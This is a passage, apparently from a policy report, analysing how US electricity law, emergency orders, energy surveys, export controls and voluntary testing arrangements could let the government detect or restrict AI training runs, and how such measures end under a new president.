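| April 16, 2026 | FERC says it will act by the end of June | 175 |
| June 18, 2026 | FERC orders grid operators to defend or change their tariffs | 238 |
| November 16, 2026 | Major grid operators file proposals | 389 |

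Wright had asked for final action by April 30, 2026. FERC instead issued an order in June to each of the six regional operators it regulates. In the order to PJM, FERC preliminarily found that PJM's tariff appeared unjust and unreasonable because it didn't explain clearly how PJM would study and serve large loads. PJM had 60 days to defend the tariff or say what changes would fix it, and could ask for up to 90 more days to work out a proposal with its members.

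*Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that this fell short of what the Trump administration wanted. But FERC had a practical reason to avoid a national rule, which all of its opponents could have challenged at once. Willkie (2026), a law firm, compares the June orders to earlier proceedings in which FERC obtained better tariffs from one company at a time while limiting its exposure to lawsuits. FERC kept some pressure on the grid operators, with Commissioner David LaCerte warning that it would dictate solutions if they failed to act, according to *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

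#### What large loads would have to do

FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site that uses at least 50 megawatts at its peak and connects at more than 69 kilovolts. Each operator can propose its own definition.

The application process FERC described would reveal a good deal about planned clusters. The applicant would pay a non-refundable fee, meet financial or construction milestones, and describe how the site would use electricity. It would also have to disclose similar requests for the same customer elsewhere, because developers often apply in several places and build in only one. A service agreement would set out the customer's continuing operating duties after connection.

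These duties would usually fall on the data center's utility, which buys transmission service on its behalf, and the utility would pass them on by contract. They would apply only to future arrangements. FERC told PJM to avoid disrupting existing commercial agreements and to give companies time to finish agreements that were close to completion.

*Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reported that PJM responded on November 16 by proposing to study new power plants and new large loads together in a single one-year review. Other operators' proposals focused on flexible loads, cost transparency and rules for customers that bring their own generating capacity. FERC still has to decide whether to accept the proposals. More than a year after Wright's directive, his proceeding has not produced a new duty for data centers.

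#### The objection from the states

State regulators objected to Wright's proposal because connecting retail customers had traditionally been their responsibility. FERC avoided much of the dispute by claiming authority over only part of the process. It asserted exclusive authority over how operators study transmission service for large loads, because those studies determine which upgrades are necessary and the cost of upgrades goes into federally regulated rates. It left states to regulate retail sales, decide which companies may make them, and oversee the siting and construction of data centers, and it declined to say who controls the rest of the connection process.

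The grid operator PJM proposed to curtail large loads that didn't bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). If FERC won't let a grid operator disfavor some data centers when electricity is scarce, it would have great difficulty justifying a rule that disfavored them because of the models they train.

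### Whether a connection rule could carry AI conditions

If FERC tried to bar clusters above 50 MW from connecting to the grid until their developers had tested their models for dangerous abilities, the main obstacle would be *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976). The NAACP had asked FERC's predecessor to prohibit job discrimination by the companies it regulated, citing the Federal Power Act's references to the "public interest". The Supreme Court held that those words take their meaning from the purposes of the laws the commission administers, mainly plentiful supplies of electricity and gas at reasonable prices, and are not a general license to promote the public welfare. The commission could consider discrimination only to the extent that it affected matters such as customers' rates.

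Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon has even less to do with electricity rates than a utility's hiring practices do. The condition would also treat customers with identical effects on the grid differently, which the Act forbids unless FERC can identify a relevant difference between them.

FERC and NERC have much more freedom to regulate how a cluster behaves electrically. In a training run, tens of thousands of chips may calculate together, pause to exchange results, and then resume. "The Llama 3 Herd of Models," a 2024 paper from Meta, reports that this could change a data center's demand by tens of megawatts almost instantly. A reliability rule could limit the size or speed of these swings. It could also require a data center to send the operator live measurements of its power use, or to stay connected through brief faults like the one in Virginia.

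Such rules could make training more expensive or slower without mentioning AI. A developer might have to buy batteries, keep some chips busy with useless calculations during pauses, or accept a lower maximum load. NERC might also require a data center to secure its power control equipment against hackers, since someone who could switch off 1,000 MW could destabilize the grid. The same reasoning wouldn't justify a rule on protecting model weights, because their theft wouldn't affect the power supply.

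A developer might also agree to use less electricity when the grid is under stress in return for an earlier connection. The grid operator could then slow a training run, but only under the grid conditions specified in the agreement.

### Emergency orders under section 202(c)

The Energy Secretary can act much faster under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. He must first determine that an emergency exists because of "a sudden increase in the demand for electric energy", a shortage of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, or another cause. He may then order temporary connections between facilities and require whatever generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity he thinks will best meet the emergency.

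The Energy Secretary can issue an emergency order without giving notice or holding a hearing. If the order conflicts with an environmental law, it can last no more than 90 days, but he can renew it repeatedly. According to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*, a company is legally protected for actions it takes to comply, even if a court later overturns the order.

For decades, the department used this power mainly during storms, heat waves and other short crises. According to the same article, it issued 21 orders from 1977 to 2024 and 61 in the two years before the court ruling the article discusses. Many of the recent orders kept old power plants open. In May 2025, a week before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to retire, the department ordered its owner to keep it available for 90 days, then renewed the order several times. The department argued that growing demand and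 the closure of other plants had created a continuing emergency.

The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that argument in 2026 and vacated a Campbell order. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026) explains that the court described section 202(c) as a narrow, last-resort power for immediate threats to reliability. The department's own regulations had long defined an emergency as an "unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy". Benesch expects that, because of the *Loper Bright* decision, courts will judge for themselves whether an emergency is genuine.

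Judicial review was slow, however. A challenger must ask the department to reconsider before going to an appeals court. The petition in the Campbell case dates from July 2025, and the judges heard arguments in May 2026. By then the plant had stayed open almost a year past its planned closing date.

### Backup generators and the January 2026 storm

The orders most directly related to AI computing concerned data centers' backup generators. On January 22, 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told grid operators to be ready to use them. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, asked for an order two days later, and Wright signed the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* that evening. It allowed ERCOT to direct data centers and other large customers to run their backup generators as a last resort before or while it cut off ordinary customers. The order expired after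 three days.

ERCOT's *Notice of U.S. Department of Energy Section 202(c) Order Affecting Certain Customers* (2026) describes how this would have worked. The Energy Department identified data centers for ERCOT, which notified each of them. If the grid ran short of power, ERCOT would email the data centers, which would have to switch promptly to their own generators. Most backup generators can't safely feed the grid, so a data center would help by disconnecting some of its equipment from the grid and running it on its own power. ERCOT told utilities that they wouldn't have to do anything if a data center disobeyed. The order didn't cover generators at hospitals, emergency call centers, water plants and other critical facilities.

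On January 26 the department issued similar orders for PJM and for Duke Energy in the Carolinas. The orders were binding on data centers, but PJM and ERCOT never asked them to start their generators during or immediately after the storm, according to Bisnow. Demand stayed below critical levels.

Wright has used the same approach several times since. In May 2026, an unusual heat wave left PJM expecting less than 5,800 MW of reserves, so it asked for permission to move data centers onto backup power to avoid cutting off homes. The next day, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) granted the request for three days. BGR's *Heatwaves Push US To Use Emergency Energy Backups* (2026) reports that Wright issued another order for PJM on June 30 and extended it before the July 4 holiday. A further order ran until October 16, when many power plants were closed for maintenance, according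 to UA.News' *US DOE allows PJM to switch data centers to backup power*.

These orders are easier to defend than the Campbell orders. In January and May the grid operators had asked for help with a particular period of bad weather, and the orders lasted only days.

### Whether an emergency order could stop a training run

None of the backup orders required a data center to stop computing. A developer could continue its training run on its own generators until the fuel ran out. But some AI data centers don't have enough backup power for all their chips, because training is less urgent than serving customers and the owners would rather spend the money on more computing. If ordered off the grid, such a site would have to shut down part of its cluster.

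In a severe shortage, utilities also disconnect customers without their consent, and ERCOT warned data centers that the January order wouldn't exempt them. Such an outage could stop a training run immediately, but probably not for long. Developers regularly save a copy of the partly trained model so that they can resume after a fault. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 and still kept its chips doing useful work more than 90 percent of the time. A three-day outage would delay a 100-day run by about three days, plus the time needed to redo any work done since the last saved copy.

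If the Energy Secretary wanted to cut off a data center because he feared an AI model running there, he could argue that the power to order "delivery" of electricity to homes includes the power to withhold it from someone else. This is plausible in a real shortage, when somebody has to go without. If there is enough electricity for everyone, the model's danger isn't an electricity emergency, and the

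phrase "other causes" doesn't make it one. The Campbell ruling makes this argument even harder, since the court rejected even a claim about the future adequacy of the power supply.

In a real shortage, the administration might choose to cut off AI data centers first. A court would probably accept that choice if the administration could show that data centers used a lot of electricity and that cutting them off would do less harm than cutting off homes or hospitals. The court would be more suspicious if the administration singled out one developer and left similar data centers running.

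Section 215A of the Act, which Congress added in 2015, gives the president a separate power to declare a grid security emergency if a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse or a solar storm endangers critical electric equipment. The Energy Secretary can then order protective measures for up to 15 days at a time. The orders can apply to users of the equipment as well as its owners and operators. If AI agents in a known data center were attacking utilities' control systems, the Secretary would have a good argument for disconnecting it. This is the only electricity power that an AI system's actions could trigger. The Secretary would still need evidence of an attack or of imminent danger, so he couldn't use the power merely because a model in training might eventually learn to hack the grid.

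### Compulsory energy surveys

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, can demand information under a power similar to section 705 of the Defense Production Act. A 1974 law lets it require reports from anyone engaged in "major energy consumption", which plainly includes the operator of a large data center.

EIA tested this power on cryptocurrency miners, who fill buildings with specialized computers to earn digital currency. In January 2024 it asked the White House budget office for emergency clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. It argued that the rising price of Bitcoin would attract more mining, which might strain the grid in cold weather. The budget office approved the request on January 26, and EIA told 82 mining companies to report their electricity use and details of their machines. A company that refused risked a civil penalty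 of more than $10,000 a day.

Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, sued in federal court in Waco, Texas, on February 22. They argued that there was no emergency and that EIA should have asked for public comments first. Judge Alan Albright temporarily blocked the survey the next day. On March 1, five weeks after the survey began, EIA agreed to withdraw it, destroy the answers it had already received, and publish any new proposal for 60 days of comment.

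The lawsuit was about EIA's shortcut and didn't settle how much EIA can ask under the 1974 law. EIA could survey AI data centers through the slower ordinary clearance process. It could certainly ask about their location, maximum demand, monthly consumption and backup generators. It could probably also ask how many chips they have, since the number and type of machines affect future demand, and it asked miners similar questions. A question about a model's ability to write malware would be outside the law's energy purposes.

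The government might not be able to use a company's survey answers against it. EIA conducts some surveys under a federal confidentiality law that limits the use of answers to statistical purposes, so it couldn't pass those answers to BIS for enforcement. For other surveys, EIA reserves the right to share answers with other agencies. Officials who wanted to find training clusters would have to choose a survey that allows sharing from the start, which would give companies more reason to sue.

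### From megawatts to operations

Electricity use can show a cluster's location and rough size. Suppose a data center draws 100 MW. Cooling and electrical losses take a fifth, leaving 80 MW for computers. Each Nvidia H100, with its share of the server and network, needs about 1.4 kW, and each newer B200 needs about 2 kW. If the chips perform 16-bit operations at 40 percent of full speed, the site could do the following.

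| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the site can power | 57,000 | 40,000 |
| Peak operations per second, per chip | 0.99 × 10^15 | 2.25 × 10^15 |
| Actual operations per second, whole site | 2.3 × 10^19 | 3.6 × 10^19 |
| Days to complete 10^26 operations | 51 | 32 |
| Days to complete 10^27 operations | 512 | 322 |

A developer wanting to complete 10^27 operations in 100 days would therefore need about 320 MW with B200s or 510 MW with H100s. A site of that size would be hard to hide because it would need a substation, transmission lines and a utility that had agreed to supply it. FERC's suggested 50 MW threshold would cover much smaller clusters. A new 50 MW site full of B200s could complete 10^26 operations in just over two months.

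The estimate becomes much less certain if officials don't know which chips a site uses. B200s do about 60 percent more work than H100s with the same electricity. Training with 8-bit operations could almost double the total again, and poor engineering could halve it. An official who knew only that a site used 100 MW for 100 days might reasonably estimate anywhere from 1 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 operations. That estimate is enough to identify sites worth investigating, but not to prove that a company exceeded a legal threshold.

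Electricity records also don't show what a cluster computes. The same 100 MW could train one very large model, train dozens of small ones, answer questions from millions of users, or mine Bitcoin. The pattern of use offers some clues. A chatbot's power use tends to rise and fall with the time of day, while a large training run's stays high for weeks apart from rapid swings. But operators can smooth those swings with batteries or dummy calculations, and a grid reliability rule may require them to, which would make training harder to recognize. Splitting a run among several sites could also hide it from electricity monitoring.

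Officials would therefore need another power, such as section 705 of the Defense Production Act, to find out what was running. They could use electricity records to decide which companies to ask and to check the answers. If a developer reported a run of only 10^25 operations at a site that had used 300 MW for three months, officials would have good reason to demand its computing logs.

### Sites with their own power

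Some developers build their own power plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Which federal powers still apply to them depends on whether the site is connected to the grid at all.

FERC treats a data center beside a grid-connected power plant as a user of the grid. Its December 2025 order told PJM to offer such sites three kinds of transmission service, depending on how much electricity they take from the grid and how reliably they need it. Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads* explains that even a data center that takes no electricity from the grid must pay toward keeping the grid's frequency steady and restarting the grid after a blackout. The June 2026 order excludes these sites from its definition of a large load because FERC regulates them separately.

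A data center with no grid connection avoids FERC's transmission rules, NERC's standards and the risk that a utility will disconnect it in a shortage. EIA can still survey it as a major energy consumer. Gas turbines usually need air pollution permits, which state or local agencies generally issue under federal law, and a new interstate gas pipeline needs FERC's approval. The Energy Secretary could also argue that section 202(c) allows him to order a temporary connection and require the data center's power plant to supply the public grid. That would take power away from the data center, but building the connection could take longer than the emergency lasts.

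### The Texas pause

In August 2026 the governor of Texas paused data-center connections. States can intervene more directly than the federal government because they regulate retail service and construction. Texas also shares less control of its grid with FERC than other states do. A 2025 Texas law already sets connection rules for customers of 75 MW or more and lets grid officials require new customers of that size to reduce their use in an emergency.

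FERC would have trouble doing the same nationally. It has no authority over retail service or the siting of data centers, and it must prevent undue discrimination against transmission customers. Wright had asked FERC to speed up connections.

A pause on grid connections can keep a developer from expanding whether or not its models are dangerous. It doesn't stop training at sites that are already connected, and a company can build in another state, such as Ohio. A president would need the cooperation of many governors or a new law to get the same result nationwide.

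### The test cases

Electricity law can help the government find the domestic training run. A run of 10^27 operations needs hundreds of megawatts to finish within a few months, and EIA could require the company to report its consumption. If the data center isn't built yet, FERC's proposed rules would alert the grid operator to the project before it opened, and a slow or expensive connection could delay it. The rules would have little effect on a data center that is already running. An emergency order might interrupt the run for a few days during a real shortage, but the Energy Secretary couldn't make the company test the model before resuming.

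The law treats the rented cluster almost the same way, because what matters is the load on the grid. The utility's customer is the cloud company, and the utility may not know that a foreign developer has rented the chips. EIA could ask the cloud company how much electricity the site uses and perhaps how many chips it has. Questions about who rents them would fit better under IEEPA.

These powers generally don't cover data centers abroad. FERC regulates transmission in the United States, and EIA can't easily compel answers from a foreign company with no American business. The main exception is a data center in Canada or Mexico that uses electricity from the United States, because companies need the Energy Department's permission to export electricity. The department could attach conditions to protect the American power supply, but the data center might still be able to buy electricity locally.

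## How a measure ends through expiry, repeal or a new president

When an administration restricts AI computing without Congress, the next one can usually remove the restriction without Congress too. Some measures can end in an afternoon, while others take a year of procedure to remove or expire on a fixed date unless Congress renews them.

### What it takes to end each kind of measure

| What ends | Who acts | What the law requires |
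|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | A new order, with no reasons |
| "Is informed" letter | BIS | A second letter |
| Enforcement of a rule | The agency | Usually just a decision to stop |
| BIS export rule | BIS | A replacement rule, without notice and comment |
| Ordinary final rule | The agency | Notice and comment, and reasons that satisfy a court |
| National emergency | The president | A proclamation, or no renewal by the anniversary |
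| Statute with an expiry date | Nobody | Congress misses the date |
| Any of these | Congress | A bill or joint resolution that the president signs, or that passes over his veto |

When a president revokes an order, any final rule already issued under it stays in force until the agency repeals it, as long as a statute supports the rule. This makes an ordinary final rule the hardest of these measures for a new administration to remove. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the government had repealed a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, arguing that carmakers would install belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court held that an agency must justify a repeal as carefully as a new rule, and that this agency hadn't explained why it didn't simply require airbags. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Court added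 that an agency needs good reasons for a new policy but doesn't have to prove it is better than the old one.

The Court applied similar reasoning to a much less formal measure in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The Obama administration had used a memorandum to protect certain immigrants from deportation if they had arrived as children. The Trump administration tried to end the program in 2017 with another memorandum. The Court set that decision aside because the department hadn't considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the program's other benefits, or how much people relied on the program.

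These cases do little to protect export controls, because they apply a part of the Administrative Procedure Act from which BIS is exempt. Rules under the Defense Production Act and the emergency statute don't have that exemption, so Commerce would have to defend repealing them, but only someone harmed by the repeal can sue. Insurers could sue in *State Farm* because they pay for crash injuries. If Commerce dropped a duty to report training runs, the companies that had to report would benefit, and a citizen worried about AI would probably lack the concrete injury that federal courts require.

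A national emergency ends when the president proclaims it over, or on its anniversary if he hasn't published a renewal in the previous 90 days. The government can still punish violations committed before it ended. Congress can also end an emergency, under a fast procedure that avoids a Senate filibuster. The two houses could originally do this without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), and Congress now has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency over the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. In April 2023 President Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency, which he had already planned to end a month later.

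Congress can cancel a recent rule by joint resolution under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Senators can't filibuster the resolution, and the agency can't issue substantially the same rule again unless a later law allows it. If an agency issues a rule late in a session, Congress gets a new period to cancel it in the next session. The Act is most useful just after the presidency changes parties, because the president can veto the resolution and rarely wants to cancel his own administration's rules. In 2025, Congress and Trump used the Act to cancel more than a dozen Biden administration rules.

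### The end of Executive Order 14110

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, in one line of an order that canceled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked AI order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his own AI policy.

At that point BIS had sent AI developers one compulsory survey, almost a year earlier, and had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. Both were easy to end, because the proposed rule bound nobody and BIS could leave it unfinished, while no order now required Commerce to repeat the survey. But the statute and the delegation to Commerce were still in effect, so the department could have sent another survey the next day.

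Congress might have canceled the rule even if BIS had finished it. Republicans took control of both houses in January 2025 and could use the Congressional Review Act against rules that agencies had issued since about August 2024. BIS didn't announce its proposal until September. Cancellation would also have barred BIS from issuing a similar rule later, leaving the rule's supporters worse off than if BIS had abandoned the proposal. To avoid this risk, Commerce would have had to finish the rule within about nine months of Biden's order.

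### The Diffusion Rule, unenforced and then rescinded

The AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip exports to most countries, was further along. BIS issued it as a binding rule in January 2025, and companies were to comply with its main requirements by May 15. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind it until November 19, 2026.

The announcement was fast because an agency needs no procedure to stop enforcing a rule. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts presume that they cannot review such decisions. But the announcement protected exporters less than a repeal would have. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so a later administration could in theory have pursued a company for shipping chips in 2025 without a license the rule required. The company would have answered that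 it relied on BIS's announcement, and it would probably have won. BIS could also have reversed the announcement as quickly as it had made it.

Non-enforcement also caused some confusion about the older controls. BIS later had to clarify that certain chip restrictions from before the Diffusion Rule still applied, according to The National Law Review. The November 2026 interim final rule, which also restricted remote access to chips, separated the two. It removed the ranking of countries, the license requirement for model weights and the special approval for data centers. It kept BIS's general program for approving trusted buyers and the worldwide control on AI chips made abroad with American technology.

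### Short extensions of the Defense Production Act

Congress wrote an expiry date into the Defense Production Act in 1950 and has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A renewal in 2018 lasted until September 30, 2025. Congress missed that deadline during a government shutdown, and most of the Act lapsed for about six weeks. Congress has since passed only short extensions.

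| Law | Enacted | New expiry date | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense bill for 2019 | August 2018 | September 30, 2025 | 6 years |
| Stopgap spending law | November 2025 | January 30, 2026 | 122 days |
| Defense bill for 2026 | December 2025 | September 30, 2026 | 243 days |
| Stopgap spending law | September 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 72 days |

Congress almost certainly enacted the latest extension of the Defense Production Act, though the evidence is indirect. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft dated August 2, would change the Act's expiry date to December 11. The Congressional Record (2026) shows the House taking up a Senate bill with a division of the same name on September 1. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that Trump signed that bill the next day, and lists several of the draft's other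 extensions among those that became law. The extension lasts 72 days, which is less time than many large training runs take.

Congress had still not passed a longer renewal in early December. The House's annual defense bill, which passed narrowly on July 22, would extend the Act through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. The Senate has not passed its own version. A July 14 vote to begin debate there failed 50–46, short of the 60 votes needed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicted that informal talks between the two chambers would settle the final text.

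By December 3, the White House had asked for another stopgap spending law lasting until March 31, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that one appeared inevitable but that leaders hadn't agreed on its terms. Funding federal agencies doesn't by itself extend the Defense Production Act, so Congress would have to add a separate provision to do that. The House's stand-alone renewal bill, H.R. 7688, would also last until 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would raise the maximum fine for refusing a demand for information to $100,000.

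#### What would remain after a lapse

Four sections of the Act have no expiry date: section 104 on wage and price controls, section 707 on protection from damages, section 708 on agreements among competitors, and section 721 on the review of foreign investments. If the rest of the Act lapsed on December 11, AI developers could still agree under section 708 to slow their training together, but the government could not use Title I to place new rated orders or allocate chips.

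It is less clear whether the power to demand information would survive. Section 705 provides two extra years for that power, but the expiry clause doesn't exempt section 705. A company that received a survey on December 12 could argue that the section had expired with everything else. The government would probably win, because the two extra years would otherwise have no effect, but the company would have a credible reason to make it go to court.

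A lapse need not stop military purchasing. Most of the Act was out of force from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the Gulf War. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush used older laws, including the Selective Service Act, to keep giving priority to orders for the armed forces. Those laws would be little help to an official who wanted chips to protect hospitals or civilian government networks.

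### Controls that lasted

BIS restricted chip exports to China on October 7, 2022. Trump kept the license requirement when he returned to office more than two years later, but he has changed his mind more than once about when to grant licenses. His administration blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, allowed sales again that summer, and agreed in December to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200.

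The scale of this change became public in November 2026, when Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By May 11 Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. With the same license requirement in place, Commerce had refused nearly all sales under Biden and approved very large ones under Trump. A company planning for the long term could expect to need a license but could not predict whether Commerce would grant it.

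The wider export control system lasted far longer on an even weaker legal basis. Its statute, the Export Administration Act of 1979, lapsed in August 1994. President Clinton declared a national emergency and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to keep the existing rules in force. Congress revived the statute in November 2000 but let it lapse again in August 2001, and President George W. Bush declared another emergency. He, Obama and Trump renewed it every year until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018. For about 23 of those 24 years, officials ran a permanent licensing system under emergency powers meant to be temporary. This weakened the system because violators faced lower fines until Congress raised the emergency statute's penalties in 2007.

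A president couldn't preserve Title I of the Defense Production Act in the same way, because a rated order that makes an American cloud company serve an American agency involves no foreign party.

### Why some controls outlast a president

Legal form partly explains why some measures outlast a change of president and others don't. Biden's AI order could end in a day because no rule based on it had gone beyond a proposal. But the Diffusion Rule and the October 2022 controls were both interim final rules that BIS issued under the same statute, and the new administration abandoned the first within four months and kept the second. Executive orders can last too. Trump's 2019 order against foreign adversaries' technology stayed in force through Biden's presidency, and Biden's officials used it to restrict Chinese software in cars.

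Differences in agency staff don't explain the contrast either, since the same agency, BIS, ran the reporting survey, the Diffusion Rule and the China controls. Experienced staff probably did help keep the export system running during its years without a statute, because licensing officers already knew the rules and could go on processing applications under a different legal authority. But each president still had to choose to renew the emergency.

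Companies' sunk costs can give them a reason to support existing controls or to seek looser ones. Exporters had spent decades classifying their products and training compliance staff, so many would have found a sudden end to the export control system disruptive. Few had spent much on complying with the Diffusion Rule, which was a week old when Biden left office. But Nvidia had spent heavily on chips designed to meet the 2022 limits, which gave it a reason to lobby for looser controls. A rule's age may matter more than these costs, because a new president can more easily drop a rule before companies and foreign governments have adjusted to it.

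Of the possible explanations for why some measures last, support from both parties fits the cases best. Many Republicans in Congress wanted tighter limits on chips for China, whereas their party's 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and leading Republicans opposed the Diffusion Rule. Presidents of both parties renewed the export emergency. But broad support didn't prevent the Defense Production Act from lapsing in 2025. The House committee that oversees it later voted unanimously to renew it, so the lapse had more to do with a crowded calendar and a shutdown than with opposition. Support in Congress for chip limits also didn't stop Trump from approving chip sales that members of both parties criticized.

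The export control system ran on emergency powers for most of the 24 years before Congress wrote it into a statute in 2018, so this codification does not explain why the system lasted that long. The October 2022 controls have lasted four years without being codified. Powers granted by statute can also expire. The 2018 defense act contained both the permanent Export Control Reform Act and a renewal of the Defense Production Act that ran out in 2025.

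There are too few cases to separate these explanations cleanly, particularly since the measures with the most support were also the ones aimed at China. But the cases suggest that a measure lasts mainly when the next president wants it or sees no gain in fighting over it. Its legal form determines how much work a president who disagrees with it must do to end it.

### What the November 2026 elections change

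Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3 and will take over the committees on January 3, 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). By December 1 they had at least 259 seats in the House, and they will have 56 in the Senate, including allied independents.

Committee chairs can hold hearings and subpoena officials and companies without Trump's consent. Lau and colleagues report that Senate Democrats have promised to investigate the administration's handling of chip exports and Nvidia's leadership. The Export Control Reform Act requires Commerce to give licensing information to the relevant committees on request. A hearing could reveal why BIS approved a sale or sent a letter, but it couldn't cancel either.

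Either house can also let a power expire by refusing to renew it. This gives Democrats a good deal of influence over the Defense Production Act if the current Congress leaves them another short extension. They could, for example, insist on limits to Title I in exchange for renewing the act. The Export Control Reform Act and the emergency statute have no expiry dates, so Democrats have no such influence over them, but they could try to use BIS's budget to forbid spending on a particular policy.

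Most other changes need Trump's signature. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) notes that the new majority will still face the Senate's 60-vote threshold and a Republican president. An ordinary bill would need votes from at least four Republican senators. A resolution ending an emergency or canceling a rule would need none, but Trump could veto it. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House, including at least 31 Republicans, and 67 in the Senate, including at least 11 Republicans.

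The Congressional Review Act would be a poor tool for Democrats who want stricter chip controls. They could probably use it against the November 2026 rule on remote access, since BIS issued it so late in the session. But Congress can only cancel a whole rule, so a resolution meant to undo this rule's repeal of the Diffusion Rule would also remove its new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. The resolution would also need the signature of the president whose administration issued the rule.

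The annual defense bill is a more promising route. Members of both parties want to add chip export limits to it, and Republican Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries have voiced support. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. A later president could not lift such a ban by changing BIS's licensing policy. Trump could veto the whole defense bill to stop it, as he did over other provisions in December 2020. Congress overrode that veto within ten days, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate.

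## Voluntary arrangements and the dispute over executive action

Most of these powers can influence a company that never receives an order. If officials ask a developer to delay a model, it may agree because it expects them to force a delay if it refuses. The government then gets much of what it wanted without finding a statute, writing a rule or defending either in court. In 2026 the Trump administration reached several arrangements with AI companies that it calls voluntary, though critics doubt that they are.

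### How an unused power changes a decision

A company asked to keep a model off the market has to compare the cost of agreeing with the cost of a possible order. Suppose it loses the same amount for every day the model is unavailable, whatever the reason. If refusing has probability p of leading to an order that lasts T days, agreeing to wait A days is cheaper when A is less than p × T.

In June 2026 OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 for 12 days at the government's request. The Commerce Department's restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 that month lasted 18 days. If refusing the request risked an 18-day order, a 12-day wait would mean a shorter expected delay only if the chance of that order was more than two in three. If the order might last 180 days, the chance would only have to be more than one in fifteen. When OpenAI announced its limited launch on June 26, Fable 5 had been unavailable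 for 14 days and nobody outside the government knew when the restriction would end.

The order's legality matters mainly because it affects how long the order stays in force. A company gains little from winning a lawsuit after a year if the judge leaves the order in force until then. An administration can therefore get results from a power that courts would probably reject, as long as they are slow to block its use. This reasoning leaves out other influences on companies, including government contracts, public opinion and their own wish to have their models tested. Threats also sometimes fail, as when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February despite the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

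### Evidence of consent and of pressure

Courts already have to separate persuasion from coercion in some free-speech cases. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group claimed that New York's financial regulator had pressured insurers to drop it because of its views. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed. Judges consider the official's wording, tone, and power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing. The rule against coercion protects only speech, and courts haven't decided whether an AI model counts as speech, but the same factors are useful for judging whether a request to delay a model is coercive.

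A company probably agrees, at least in part, with a practice it adopted before any government threat. The consulting firm EY notes that on May 5, four weeks before Trump's June order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements with several developers for access to their models before release. Those agreements came before the restriction on Fable 5 but after the Pentagon's threat.

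It would also help to know whether companies could negotiate the terms, whether those that refused suffered for it, and whether those that agreed kept cooperating once the threat had passed. Internal emails would be better evidence than press releases, because a company would publicly call the arrangement a partnership even if it had agreed out of fear.

Many companies will have mixed motives. Ball and Frazier give developers two reasons to accept a short period of government testing. It would protect them from blame if criminals later used the model in a cyberattack, and make compulsory testing less likely. It is normal for a company to agree in order to avoid a future law for the whole industry, but agreeing out of fear of an order aimed at that company alone is much closer to coercion.

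### The June order on early access

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still developing qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early.

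The order counts the 30 days of government access back from the date the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. If those partners then had the model for a month before its public release, the government could see it 60 days before the public did. News reports, including one in Newsday, instead described up to a month of vetting before public release.

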